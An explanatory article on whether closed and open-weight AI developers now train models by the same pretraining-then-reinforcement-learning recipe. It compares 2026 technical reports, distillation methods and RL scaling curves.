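# The "same recipe" thesis: do closed and open AI developers scale pretraining and reinforcement learning in the same way?

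## What the thesis claims

The "same recipe" thesis is the claim that the leading closed AI laboratories and the developers of downloadable models now build their systems by the same method and differ mainly in computing power. A developer first trains a very large neural network to predict text (pretraining), then has it attempt tasks and adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning, or RL). Scaling up either stage means using more computation for it. If the thesis is right, no laboratory can rely on its method to keep rivals from catching up, and abilities that first appear in closed models will soon appear in downloadable ones.

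"Same recipe" is a label for a thesis that people in the field state in several forms, which are not equivalent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave one of the plainest versions in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei described a pretraining phase with an RL phase on top of it, and added: "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training." His remark, based on Anthropic's own runs and results that other companies had published, is about how training behaves and leaves open who else can do the same.

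A month earlier, in *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka told Lex Fridman that he doubted any company in 2026 would have a technology that no other company had, because researchers often move between laboratories. He thought budgets and hardware would set companies apart. Nathan Lambert, then head of post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, agreed that ideas flow freely, but thought that human effort and an organisation's culture still limit what a laboratory gets done.

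By July 2026 Lambert was arguing in the newsletter Interconnects that China's AI companies have mastered the same way of building models as their leading American rivals. Lambert was writing about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and saw it as an example of scaling known areas such as data, algorithms and training environments. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis put more weight on imitation. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and reproduce it, since "nothing stays secret forever." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has complained to Patel that scaling made everyone do the same thing.

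### The stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model reads text and predicts the next token at each point. Given "Water boils at 100 degrees", it should put a high probability on "Celsius". If it does not, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Lambert told Fridman that researchers train smaller models on roughly 5 to 10 trillion, and that Alibaba has documented up to about 50 trillion for its Qwen models. Many developers finish with mid-training, a period of training on selected material such as long documents.

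Training a model to predict text also gives it broader skills. Amodei told Patel that early models, when shown a list of house prices and floor areas, would continue the pattern, performing a crude linear regression on figures that were new to them.

Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It often includes fine-tuning on examples, in which the developer pairs a request, such as "Summarise this email in one sentence", with a good summary and trains the model to reproduce the summary. RL doesn't need an example answer to copy. In the version that now gets most attention, RL with verifiable rewards, the developer sets a problem whose answer a program can check. For example, the model might make sixteen attempts at 17 × 24, showing its working each time. The program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt whose final answer is 408 and 0 to the rest, and the update makes the working in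 the successful attempts more likely. Lawfare described this as the apparent "basic formula" behind o1, the OpenAI model that drew public attention to the approach in September 2024, though OpenAI had not documented its method in any detail.

Arithmetic is the easy case, but for work with many steps, developers build an RL environment, which consists of a task, the tools for attempting it and a way of scoring the result. Big Technology describes one for banking websites. Its builders lay out almost every step that a customer could take, let the model attempt the task, and use the runs that reach the goal to adjust the weights. Rewards can also be less clear-cut, such as human judgements of which of two answers is better. Raschka's rule of thumb is that a model acquires knowledge in pretraining and learns to use it through RL.

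### Compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that a developer spends on training a model. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how good the model will be from that number, or from the size of the model and its data. In pretraining the measure is usually the loss *L*, the model's error when it predicts text that it has not seen. In its simplest form the law is a power law,

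*L* = *A* × *C*^(−α),

where *C* is compute and *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Every tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same proportion.

Loss is not what users care about, so people often talk about test scores instead. Amodei offered a made-up example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025): a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. The pattern is log-linear, meaning that each multiplication of the budget adds a fixed number of points:

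*S* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*).

Here *b* is 20 points per factor of ten. Such a line can only describe the middle of a test's score range, because no score goes above 100%.

In the same essay, Amodei uses the term 2× "compute multiplier" for an improvement in methods that halves the cost of reaching a given score. With it, the 40% model costs $5 million and the 60% model $50 million. In the formula, *C* becomes *m* × *C*, where *C* is raw compute and *m* is the product of all the multipliers a developer has found. *m* × *C* is called effective compute, and much of the dispute over the thesis is about how much *m* varies between developers.

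### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, keeps the weights on its servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM among the examples. The developer of a fully open model, such as the Allen Institute's Olmo or EleutherAI's Pythia, also publishes the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the training. Some models fall between these categories. Nvidia, for example, publishes a good part of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all of it.

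The difference between open-weight and fully open models matters more to the thesis than it may seem. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the information about its data that the standard definition of open source requires. Anyone can inspect the architectures of these models, and Raschka, who has compared many of these architectures, calls them "surprisingly similar". But similar architecture is weak evidence of a shared method if the data and RL environments stay private, and closed laboratories publish even less.

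### The "Big Blob of Compute"

The oldest root of the thesis among these statements is a document that Amodei wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It predates the scaling of language models and also had in view robotics and game-playing systems such as AlphaGo. As Amodei summarised it to Patel, clever techniques matter little and only a few things matter much. There were, Amodei thought, seven:

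1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality and breadth of the data;
4. how long training lasts;
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal in RL;
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, the numerical housekeeping that keeps a large training run stable.

Two of the seven factors concern data, although the name may suggest that only compute matters. Amodei's favourite example illustrates the third factor. OpenAI trained GPT-1, the first model in the series, on a narrow body of literary text, and getting better at that text did little to improve the model on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad collection of web pages and began to show general ability. It was also a larger model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Amodei expects broader training to have the same effect in RL, as developers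 move from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

The thesis is about which ingredients matter, and developers may still have them in different amounts. A lab could accept all seven factors and still have an advantage because it trains on a broader range of RL tasks, which nobody outside the lab would see.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that everyone now uses the same recipe may mean any of three things. The modest version is that developers all do large-scale pretraining and then large-scale RL. A stronger version adds that they get the same returns to added compute, so that two developers who each multiply their compute by ten improve by about the same amount. The strongest version is that the same amount of compute produces the same capability, whichever developer uses it. In the formula above, the modest version allows all the constants to differ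 between developers, the stronger version requires the slope *b* to match, and the strongest requires *a* and *m* to match too.

It is easy to slide from the modest version to the strongest, and an invented case shows why the slide is a mistake. Suppose that two developers, North and South, each spend 10²⁵ FLOP and divide it in the same way between pretraining and RL. North has a broad collection of text and RL tasks taken from real software projects. South's text is narrower, and its RL tasks are mostly contest mathematics. Both then sit a test of repairing faulty software, at three levels of compute:

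| Training compute | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | 30% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50% | 40% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 60% | 50% |

North and South use the same training stages, and both gain ten points for every tenfold increase in compute. But South needs ten times as much compute as North to reach the same score. On a mathematics test, South might well need less compute than North.

Real cases also support this, though none is as clean. Talking to Fridman, Raschka recalled that Olmo 3 did better than some other models despite training on less data, and Lambert, who worked on it, attributed this mostly to data quality. Moonshot reports that changes in architecture, training and data gave Kimi K3 about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, Kimi K2. Because the company's figure compares two generations of its own models, it shows that better methods can greatly reduce the compute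 needed, but not whether closed and open developers differ by that much at any one time.

Amodei does not hold the strongest version of the thesis. He told Patel that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, even at different types of coding, and that they differ more than rival cloud-computing services do. Big Technology expects the differences to grow as laboratories choose which activities to emphasise in RL.

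Even the modest version depends on how finely one describes the stages. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it ran RL for thousands of steps on a model with no earlier exposure to worked reasoning, and trained three specialists: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. "Pretraining, then RL" describes that work, but it also describes most of what anyone has done since 2022. Over that period, according to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), post-training went from a single pipeline to many specialist models that developers merge back into one. Lambert and Timbers judge that its shape changed more in the last year than in the three before. If a recipe is described loosely enough to fit every developer, it may not explain why their models perform alike.

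### The argument in premises

Put together from its various forms, the argument has four premises.

1. Closed and open developers share the stages of training.
2. The returns to RL are as regular as the returns to pretraining.
3. Differences in stack are small next to differences in compute. (The stack is everything a developer uses to carry out the recipe: architecture, data, environments, algorithms, software and hardware.)
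4. Improvements spread quickly from one developer to another.

Two conclusions are supposed to follow. Advantage comes from resources and not from method, and new capabilities reach open-weight models after a short lag.

The thesis needs its premise about RL because spending more money gives a developer a lead only if it reliably produces improvement. The public evidence for that premise looked thin when Amodei spoke. Patel objected that pretraining had well-known trends across many orders of magnitude of compute, while RL had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that companies had published log-linear gains on mathematics contests and that Anthropic saw the same across a wide variety of tasks. Steady improvement during one run is encouraging, but a scaling law in the pretraining sense must also predict what a much larger run will achieve before anyone pays for it.

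The premises about stack and spread support each other, but people can accept both for different reasons. The Big Blob view holds that stacks differ little in effect because clever techniques never mattered much. Cloutier and colleagues hold that a new technique can matter enough to open a new era, and that stacks end up alike because rivals copy it. The two views differ on what secrecy could achieve. If Cloutier and colleagues are right, a laboratory that stopped its techniques from leaking could build a lasting lead on method, and the first conclusion would fail.

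The conclusions are also in tension. If resources decide who leads, a developer with far fewer of them ought to stay well behind. Amodei argued along these lines in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that several companies could match o1 in early 2025 because everyone was still spending little on RL, and that this "crossover point" would pass as budgets grew. Budgets have grown since, yet Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the best open-weight model only about three months behind in December 2026, and Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months.

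Simple arithmetic shows what must be true for both conclusions to hold. Suppose every developer's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and the leader has *R* times as much as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's present level after log *R* / log *g* years. Amodei's rough figures are a guess of fourfold growth a year from better methods and threefold from more compute, which together put *g* at around ten. At that rate, a follower with half the leader's effective compute is about three and a half months behind, and one with a tenth of it is a year behind. A lag of a few months therefore corresponds to a small gap in effective compute. If the gap in raw compute is large, the follower must be making up the difference with a more efficient stack or by learning from the leader's outputs.

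## Do developers go through the same training stages?

The developers of the main open-weight models of 2026 all pretrained a very large network on trillions of tokens and then used RL to improve it, so the modest version of the thesis holds for them. Their technical reports show that they followed much the same plan in pretraining, although they built rather different networks. Post-training has changed so quickly that one company can describe two different procedures within six months.

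### Pretraining

These models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains hundreds of small sub-networks, called "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the router picks six of 384 experts in each layer. A model can therefore store a lot in its total parameters while using only a small active fraction of them to process each token.

The designs differ most in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Standard attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. DeepSeek compresses the stored record of earlier tokens and, in some layers, reads only the most relevant entries, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains. Moonshot replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Kimi K3 with a variant that needs less computation and carries forward a fixed-size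 summary, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Nvidia mixes attention with Mamba layers, another fixed-size design, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Microsoft and the Chinese company Xiaomi limit most layers to a short window of recent text and let about every sixth layer attend to the full text. The window is 512 tokens in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* and 128 in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

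| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Longest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 1 million tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1 million tokens |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | about 1 trillion | 35 billion | 256,000 tokens |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 1 million tokens |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 309 billion | 15 billion | 256,000 tokens |

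GLM-5.1, an update of Zhipu's GLM-5, falls in the middle of this range, with 754 billion total parameters and 40 billion active. Model size can grow a lot even within one company. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active, so Moonshot roughly tripled both figures in a year.

The amounts of training text are closer together. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, Microsoft used 30 trillion plus another 3.55 trillion in mid-training, Xiaomi used 27 trillion and Nvidia used 20 trillion. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 7 × 10²⁴ for the Microsoft and Nvidia models and 2.4 × 10²⁴ for Xiaomi's. This estimate leaves out differences in attention, but it suggests that the four developers' training compute differed by at most a factor of about four.

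They also fed in the text in a similar order. Xiaomi used general text for the first 22 trillion tokens. For the next 4 trillion, it increased the share of code and made about 5% of the mixture synthetic reasoning data. In the last trillion, it extended the model's context from 32,000 tokens to 256,000. Nvidia trained on 15 trillion tokens of varied text, then 5 trillion of higher-quality text, and added a short phase on very long documents. It counts all of this as pretraining, though others would call some of it mid-training. DeepSeek lengthened its training texts in steps from 4,000 tokens to a million and, during mid-training, added records of agents at work.

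The Olmo 3 models, which have roughly 7 to 30 billion parameters, follow the same outline of pretraining, mid-training and a long-context stage. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) reports the same outline for the smallest model in an open family that runs up to 375 billion parameters. That model has about 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on 0.6 trillion tokens of longer texts. The order of the stages does not seem to depend much on scale.

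Developers differ more in their choice of pretraining text. Microsoft used no text from language models in pretraining and tried to remove any from its sources. Nvidia generated such text, including questions modelled on the training portions of public tests. In a trial that trained an existing Nemotron model on a further 100 billion tokens, including this material raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Average mathematics scores hardly changed. Some of the GPQA gain may reflect practice with that type of question, so raw scores are a poor guide to whose pretraining is better.

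A large training run can go wrong even when it follows a plan that everyone shares. DeepSeek's loss spiked repeatedly, and it traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers. Two remedies worked, one of which has the router use slightly out-of-date weights, but DeepSeek admitted that it did not fully understand why. Nvidia's run failed twice, at about 8 trillion and 16 trillion tokens. Engineers traced the first failure to a loss of numerical precision. They never found the cause of the second, but got past it by going back to an earlier checkpoint and starting the final phase of training early. They settled on a total of 20 trillion tokens partly for this reason. A rival that copied the published plan could still run into problems like these, although it would now know some of the fixes.

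### From DeepSeek-R1 to teams of specialists

Post-training had a standard form for a while. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on human demonstrations, trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then used RL to make the language model score well on the reward model. In late 2024, the Allen Institute used a different sequence for Tülu 3. It fine-tuned the model on examples, applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and finished with RL on problems whose answers a program could check.

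DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, gave RL a much larger part. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, in which Lambert and his former colleague went through the main recipes, lays out its steps:

1. DeepSeek ran RL directly on the pretrained model, with no fine-tuning beforehand. The result, R1-Zero, supplied early examples of reasoning.
2. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on a set of reasoning examples, a "cold start" for the main run.
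3. It ran RL on reasoning tasks.
4. It had the model produce many answers, kept the good ones and used them for another round of fine-tuning.
5. It finished with a further RL run, and then trained smaller models on the large one's outputs.

These runs used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that compares each attempt at a problem with other attempts at the same problem. If four of sixteen attempts at 17 × 24 are right, the average reward is 0.25. A correct attempt scores 0.75 above the average and a wrong one 0.25 below it, so the update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences (the original version also divides by the spread of the rewards). If all sixteen are right, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

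R1 was built mainly for contest mathematics and programming. By 2026 developers also wanted their models to repair software, browse the web, follow long instructions and decline dangerous requests, and they differed in how they trained one model to do all of this. After fine-tuning GLM-5, released in February 2026, Zhipu ran RL first on reasoning, then on agentic tasks (long jobs with tools), and then on general tasks. It also used distillation across the stages, training one version of the model on the outputs of another.

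Microsoft trained its three specialist models in parallel. It then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' written reasoning and trained that model with a final round of RL. Lambert called this a conservative recipe, closer to R1 than to what DeepSeek was doing by then, and Timbers thought it was a sensible choice for a new team. In Timbers's experience, recipes often become too complex and fail when a team changes too much at once.

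DeepSeek changed its own procedure twice. For V3.2, in December 2025, it trained six specialist models with RL, fine-tuned one model on their outputs and finished with a single RL run on a mixture of tasks. For V4, in April 2026, it used more than ten specialists and replaced the mixed RL run with multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Xiaomi introduced the method under this name with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026. The developer first trains a separate teacher for each field, usually by fine-tuning a copy of the model on examples from that field and then running RL on the copy. Xiaomi had about six teachers. Nvidia had more than ten, including one for science and mathematics, one for conversation, and one for following instructions and admitting ignorance. Nvidia made its competitive-programming teacher by running more RL on the science and mathematics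 teacher, using only the 3,500 problems left after it removed those the model already solved every time.

Next, a general model, the student, attempts tasks from all the fields. Each attempt goes to the teacher for that task's field. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher gives the probabilities it would have assigned to the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

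"On-policy" means that the model in training generates the text it is trained on. The student therefore receives corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, which it would not encounter if it were trained only on the teacher's answers.

*DeepSeek-V4* states the objective as a weighted sum over the teachers:

*L* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × KL(*S* ‖ *T*ᵢ).

*S* is the student, *T*ᵢ is teacher number *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight that the developer gives to that teacher. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At one point in the text it equals

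KL(*S* ‖ *T*) = Σᵥ *S*(*v*) × ln[*S*(*v*) / *T*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero when student and teacher agree. Researchers call this the reverse KL because the student's probabilities do the weighting, so the student pays mainly for putting weight on tokens that the teacher thinks unlikely. In the forward version the teacher's probabilities do the weighting, and the student pays mainly for neglecting tokens that the teacher favours.

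Suppose the task is "Is 91 prime? If not, name its smallest prime factor." The right answer is "No", then "7", but the student writes "No", then "3". To keep the sums short, assume that only two tokens are possible at each point:

| Point in the answer | Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | No | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second token | 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
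| | 7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

At the first token the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. At the second it is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. Nearly all of the correction therefore goes to the second token, the factor, where the student went wrong. RL that rewards the final answer would have scored the whole attempt zero and discouraged "No" along with "3".

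A version that needs less compute uses only the token the student wrote, with ln(*T*/*S*) as the reward. In the example, "No" gets a reward of +0.12 and "3" gets −2.08. Averaged over many attempts, these rewards equal the full calculation with its sign reversed, but any single attempt gives a noisier signal. This version is also easy to add to a developer's existing RL software. Timbers, who had been discussing how to add it at the Allen Institute, said it took only a few changes to the part of the system that updates the weights.

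#### Why developers adopted it

Interconnects gives technical and organisational reasons. When a developer mixes mathematics, programming and agentic work in one RL run, improving one eventually weakens another. Training specialist models avoids this conflict and lets separate teams work at the same time. Lambert put a lot of weight on the ability to divide work between teams, because an organisation's structure limits how complicated its recipe can be. Researchers had also become better at on-policy distillation by then. DeepSeek similarly says that the method largely avoids the losses it associates with mixed RL runs and with averaging the weights of several models.

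Nvidia published the most useful measurements of how well it works. It gave the student a general round of RL, followed by two rounds of distillation, and compared the result with the teachers:

| Test | Student before distillation | After two rounds | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (work at a command line) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
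| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The student outperformed its teacher on command-line work, perhaps because it had learned something useful from the other teachers. It closed only about a sixth of the gap with its teacher on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Nvidia suggests that this teacher did better because it was trained on extra data, which came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and which the student had never seen. A teacher can only give feedback on what the student writes, so it has little chance to reward the right line of reasoning if the student almost never starts on it.

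The same problem appeared when the student and teachers had learned from different examples. Nvidia's teams had built them in parallel, and the models' styles had diverged. Just before distillation, Nvidia lightly fine-tuned the student on data like the teachers'. The student scored 46.7 on GDPval, a test of professional office work, with this fine-tuning and 35.3 without it.

These results compare the student with an earlier version of itself and with its teachers, so they don't show that the method beats Microsoft's simpler approach of fine-tuning on the specialists' written reasoning. Timbers said the size of any such advantage was unclear. The evidence that distillation is a better recipe, and not just a more convenient one for a large organisation, is still fairly weak.

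#### One name for several procedures

Developers who use the method also disagree about how to do it, though each could be right about its own systems. DeepSeek calculates the divergence over its whole vocabulary because it considers the less compute-intensive version noisy and prone to unstable training. This takes some engineering, since the vocabulary has more than 100,000 entries and each teacher may have trillions of parameters. Nvidia tried matching the teachers' wider distributions and found that it did no better overall, and consistently worse on some agentic tests such as Terminal Bench. It suspects that a teacher's full set of probabilities becomes unreliable when the student has generated text that the teacher would never have written.

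Xiaomi combines the teachers' signal with an ordinary reward for completing the task correctly. Moonshot uses the version that takes less computation for Kimi K3 and caps the size of the reward, according to *Kimi K3*, a summary by the newsletter ArXivIQ. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a November report on a model for engineering work, uses the same name for a procedure with the forward KL, in which each teacher passes on its 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the Xiaomi and DeepSeek versions as different choices within one family. In each version, specialists supervise the student's own attempts.

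### How far the recipes have converged

In order of release, the main recipes since late 2025 combine their abilities as follows:

| Model | Release | After fine-tuning on examples |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | DPO, then RL |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | six RL specialists, fine-tuning on their outputs, mixed RL |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | about six teachers, multi-teacher distillation |
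| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | joint RL on text and images |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | RL in three successive stages |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | more than ten teachers, multi-teacher distillation |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | three RL specialists (no fine-tuning beforehand), fine-tuning on their reasoning, final RL |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | general RL, more than ten teachers, two rounds of distillation |
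| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | nine RL teachers, multi-teacher distillation |

Moonshot's change is the most revealing. Kimi K2 and K2.5 each had one joint RL stage, with images added in K2.5. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on Moonshot's technical report, describes a different procedure six months later. Moonshot trained nine teachers, one for each combination of task type (general, agentic or coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model. Developers whose training stages differed in the winter were using similar ones by the summer, which fits the cycle of imitation that Cloutier and colleagues described.

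The convergence isn't complete. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes two related models, and Nvidia used the method for only one of them. Nvidia also found that some abilities peaked after a few steps of distillation and then declined. The smallest K2-Horizon model was trained differently from the others. Its developers trained two of its specialists in parallel, merged them by arithmetic on their weights, and then used multi-teacher distillation in place of the usual fine-tuning. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), AMD still puts a DPO stage before RL, much as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3.

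This history is the basis for Lambert and Timbers's judgement that post-training had changed more in a year than in the previous three. Lambert acknowledged that Olmo 3's three-step recipe is "not representative of what all the frontier labs are doing." The Allen Institute had added reasoning to its existing recipe rather than rebuilding it around RL. Lambert thought this was easier but left less room for later improvement. Olmo 3's complexity was already straining the organisation's ability to manage it.

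Lambert also gave a technical reason why such recipes still use DPO. The Allen Institute fine-tuned Olmo 3 largely on outputs from Qwen and DeepSeek models, which differ a good deal from what its own model would write, and DPO helps correct the mismatch. A laboratory that generates examples with its own models has less of a mismatch to correct. Lambert also doubted that R1's approach would have been useful at Olmo 3's size. A simple recipe may be enough for a small model and a small team.

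Outsiders can study Olmo 3 in full, but its post-training is a poor guide to what larger developers do. Those developers' recipes are closer to the frontier, but outsiders can see much less of them, which makes the thesis harder to test.

### What closed laboratories disclose

Closed laboratories usually name their training stages but say little about what each involves. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI declined to give the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data construction or training method. Its o1 system card (2024) says that OpenAI used large-scale RL to teach the model to reason in a chain of thought, but not which tasks or how much compute it used. System cards are mainly safety documents. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 (2025) lists broad sources of data, such as public web pages, third-party material and conversations from users who had consented.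 Google went a little further in its Gemini 2.5 report (2025), confirming a mixture-of-experts design but not giving the number of parameters.

Amodei, who is in a position to know, has described RL on top of pretraining, and his account supports the modest version of the thesis for Anthropic. It does not settle whether Anthropic trains specialists, how it combines them, or how it divides compute between the stages. Lambert said that the division of compute is about the hardest thing to learn from a lab, because it reveals where the company expects progress to come from.

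Smaller developers of closed models are sometimes more forthcoming. Lambert pointed to a talk in which Sasha Rush explained how the coding company Cursor combines on-policy distillation with checkable rewards in its model Composer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may now use something like multi-teacher distillation. This inference is reasonable because researchers move between laboratories and all the laboratories face the same conflicts between skills, but it relies heavily on reports from other companies. Lambert described DeepSeek's path as the path of the whole industry, but added that he meant the people who share their post-training details. The closed laboratories could have used the method a year before Xiaomi named it, or found something better.

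Open-weight developers also leave details out of their published recipes. Moonshot did not mention multi-teacher distillation for K2.5, and Lambert warned that recipes that look different on paper may be closer in practice, because each company chooses how to present its work. Recipes that look alike can also differ in practice, since several procedures go by the name "multi-teacher distillation".

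### When two recipes count as the same

"Pretraining, then RL" is still a fair summary, though DeepSeek-V4 fits it less neatly because it drops the mixed RL run. Its teacher models learn by RL on tasks, and the final model learns by imitating the teachers on its own attempts. This could count as a new stage or, since the software is nearly the same, as a variety of RL in which the reward comes from the teachers, but the label matters less than whether the change affects what the model can do.

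Some training details matter little. Microsoft AI found hardly any difference between two popular formulas for spreading work evenly among the experts in its network, as long as it measured the balance over a large enough batch. Developers normally build a model's image-processing part from an existing image model, but Moonshot trained Kimi K3's from scratch. It got about the same results on vision tests, with a steadier training run.

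Other details that summaries usually omit also have large effects. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes trials of short-window attention on a 32-billion-parameter model. Xiaomi added one adjustable number to each attention unit, which lets the unit ignore the text when nothing in it is relevant. This raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 54.9 to 58.3. Widening the window from 128 tokens to 512 barely changed general scores but cut the score on one long-text test from 34.4 to 19.6. Microsoft uses a 512-token window in MAI-Thinking-1, presumably because it works well enough with the rest of that design.

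Developers also disagree about RL settings. Timbers noted that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both vary the temperature, which controls how random the model's attempts are, during training. One team reported that it should start high and fall, and the other that it should start low and rise. Timbers also suspected that some changes in recipes are due to fashion. For example, most developers had moved away from RL on human preferences, yet Nvidia reported large gains from it in Nemotron 3 Super.

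Almost all of these trials compare a developer's recipe with a slightly altered version of itself. They can show that a detail matters in one system, but a setting that helps Xiaomi may do nothing for Microsoft. To show that two whole recipes are equivalent, someone would have to train a model with each, using the same compute, and see whether the models were equally good.

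## Does reinforcement learning scale as pretraining does?

RL is fairly predictable in the short term. Researchers can forecast the second half of a stable run quite well from the first half, and at least one closed developer has published smooth gains from its own training. But the thesis depends on much longer-range forecasts, which developers can make for pretraining. Nobody has published one for RL at the scale of the leading models, and the best experiments suggest that how far RL can improve a model depends on the recipe as well as on compute.

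### Two kinds of curve

In pretraining, the loss falls as a power law in compute, proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute. If α is 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Fuller versions of the formula add a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. The law holds over a very wide range of compute. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

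Researchers usually report RL results as a success rate, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves. When they plot this rate against the logarithm of compute, the points often lie close to a straight line over some range. The line cannot continue forever, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The curve may level off well below that, because RL has nothing to reward on a problem the model never solves.

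Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve. In simplified form it is

*S* = *A* / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*).

*S* is the success rate and *C* is the compute spent on RL. *A* is the ceiling that the recipe approaches with unlimited compute, *M* is the compute at which it gets halfway there, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. (The full formula also includes the model's score before RL, and describes the gain over that score.)

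Two hypothetical recipes both have *B* = 1. The quick recipe has a ceiling of 0.6 and reaches its midpoint at *C* = 1. The slow recipe has a ceiling of 0.8 and reaches its midpoint at *C* = 3.

| RL compute | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.615 |
| 100 | 0.594 | 0.777 |

The quick recipe is ahead only until the curves cross at *C* = 5, so a developer who compared the two at *C* = 1 would choose it and never get past 0.6.

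The same formula explains why straight lines are so common in published results. The quick recipe gains about 31 points between *C* = 0.3 and *C* = 3, where its curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic plot, but only 5 points between *C* = 10 and *C* = 100. Extrapolating from the middle of the curve alone would therefore greatly overestimate the gain from the next tenfold increase in *C*.

RL can be as mathematically regular as pretraining. Well past the midpoint, the distance to the ceiling is roughly *A* × (*M*/*C*)^*B*, which is also a power law. In practice, though, a developer has to know the ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early results.

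### Forecasts from long RL runs

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether such curves could predict anything. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.) Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 problems and had the model attempt each of these 16 times every 100 training steps. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fits because the early results made the estimates unstable.

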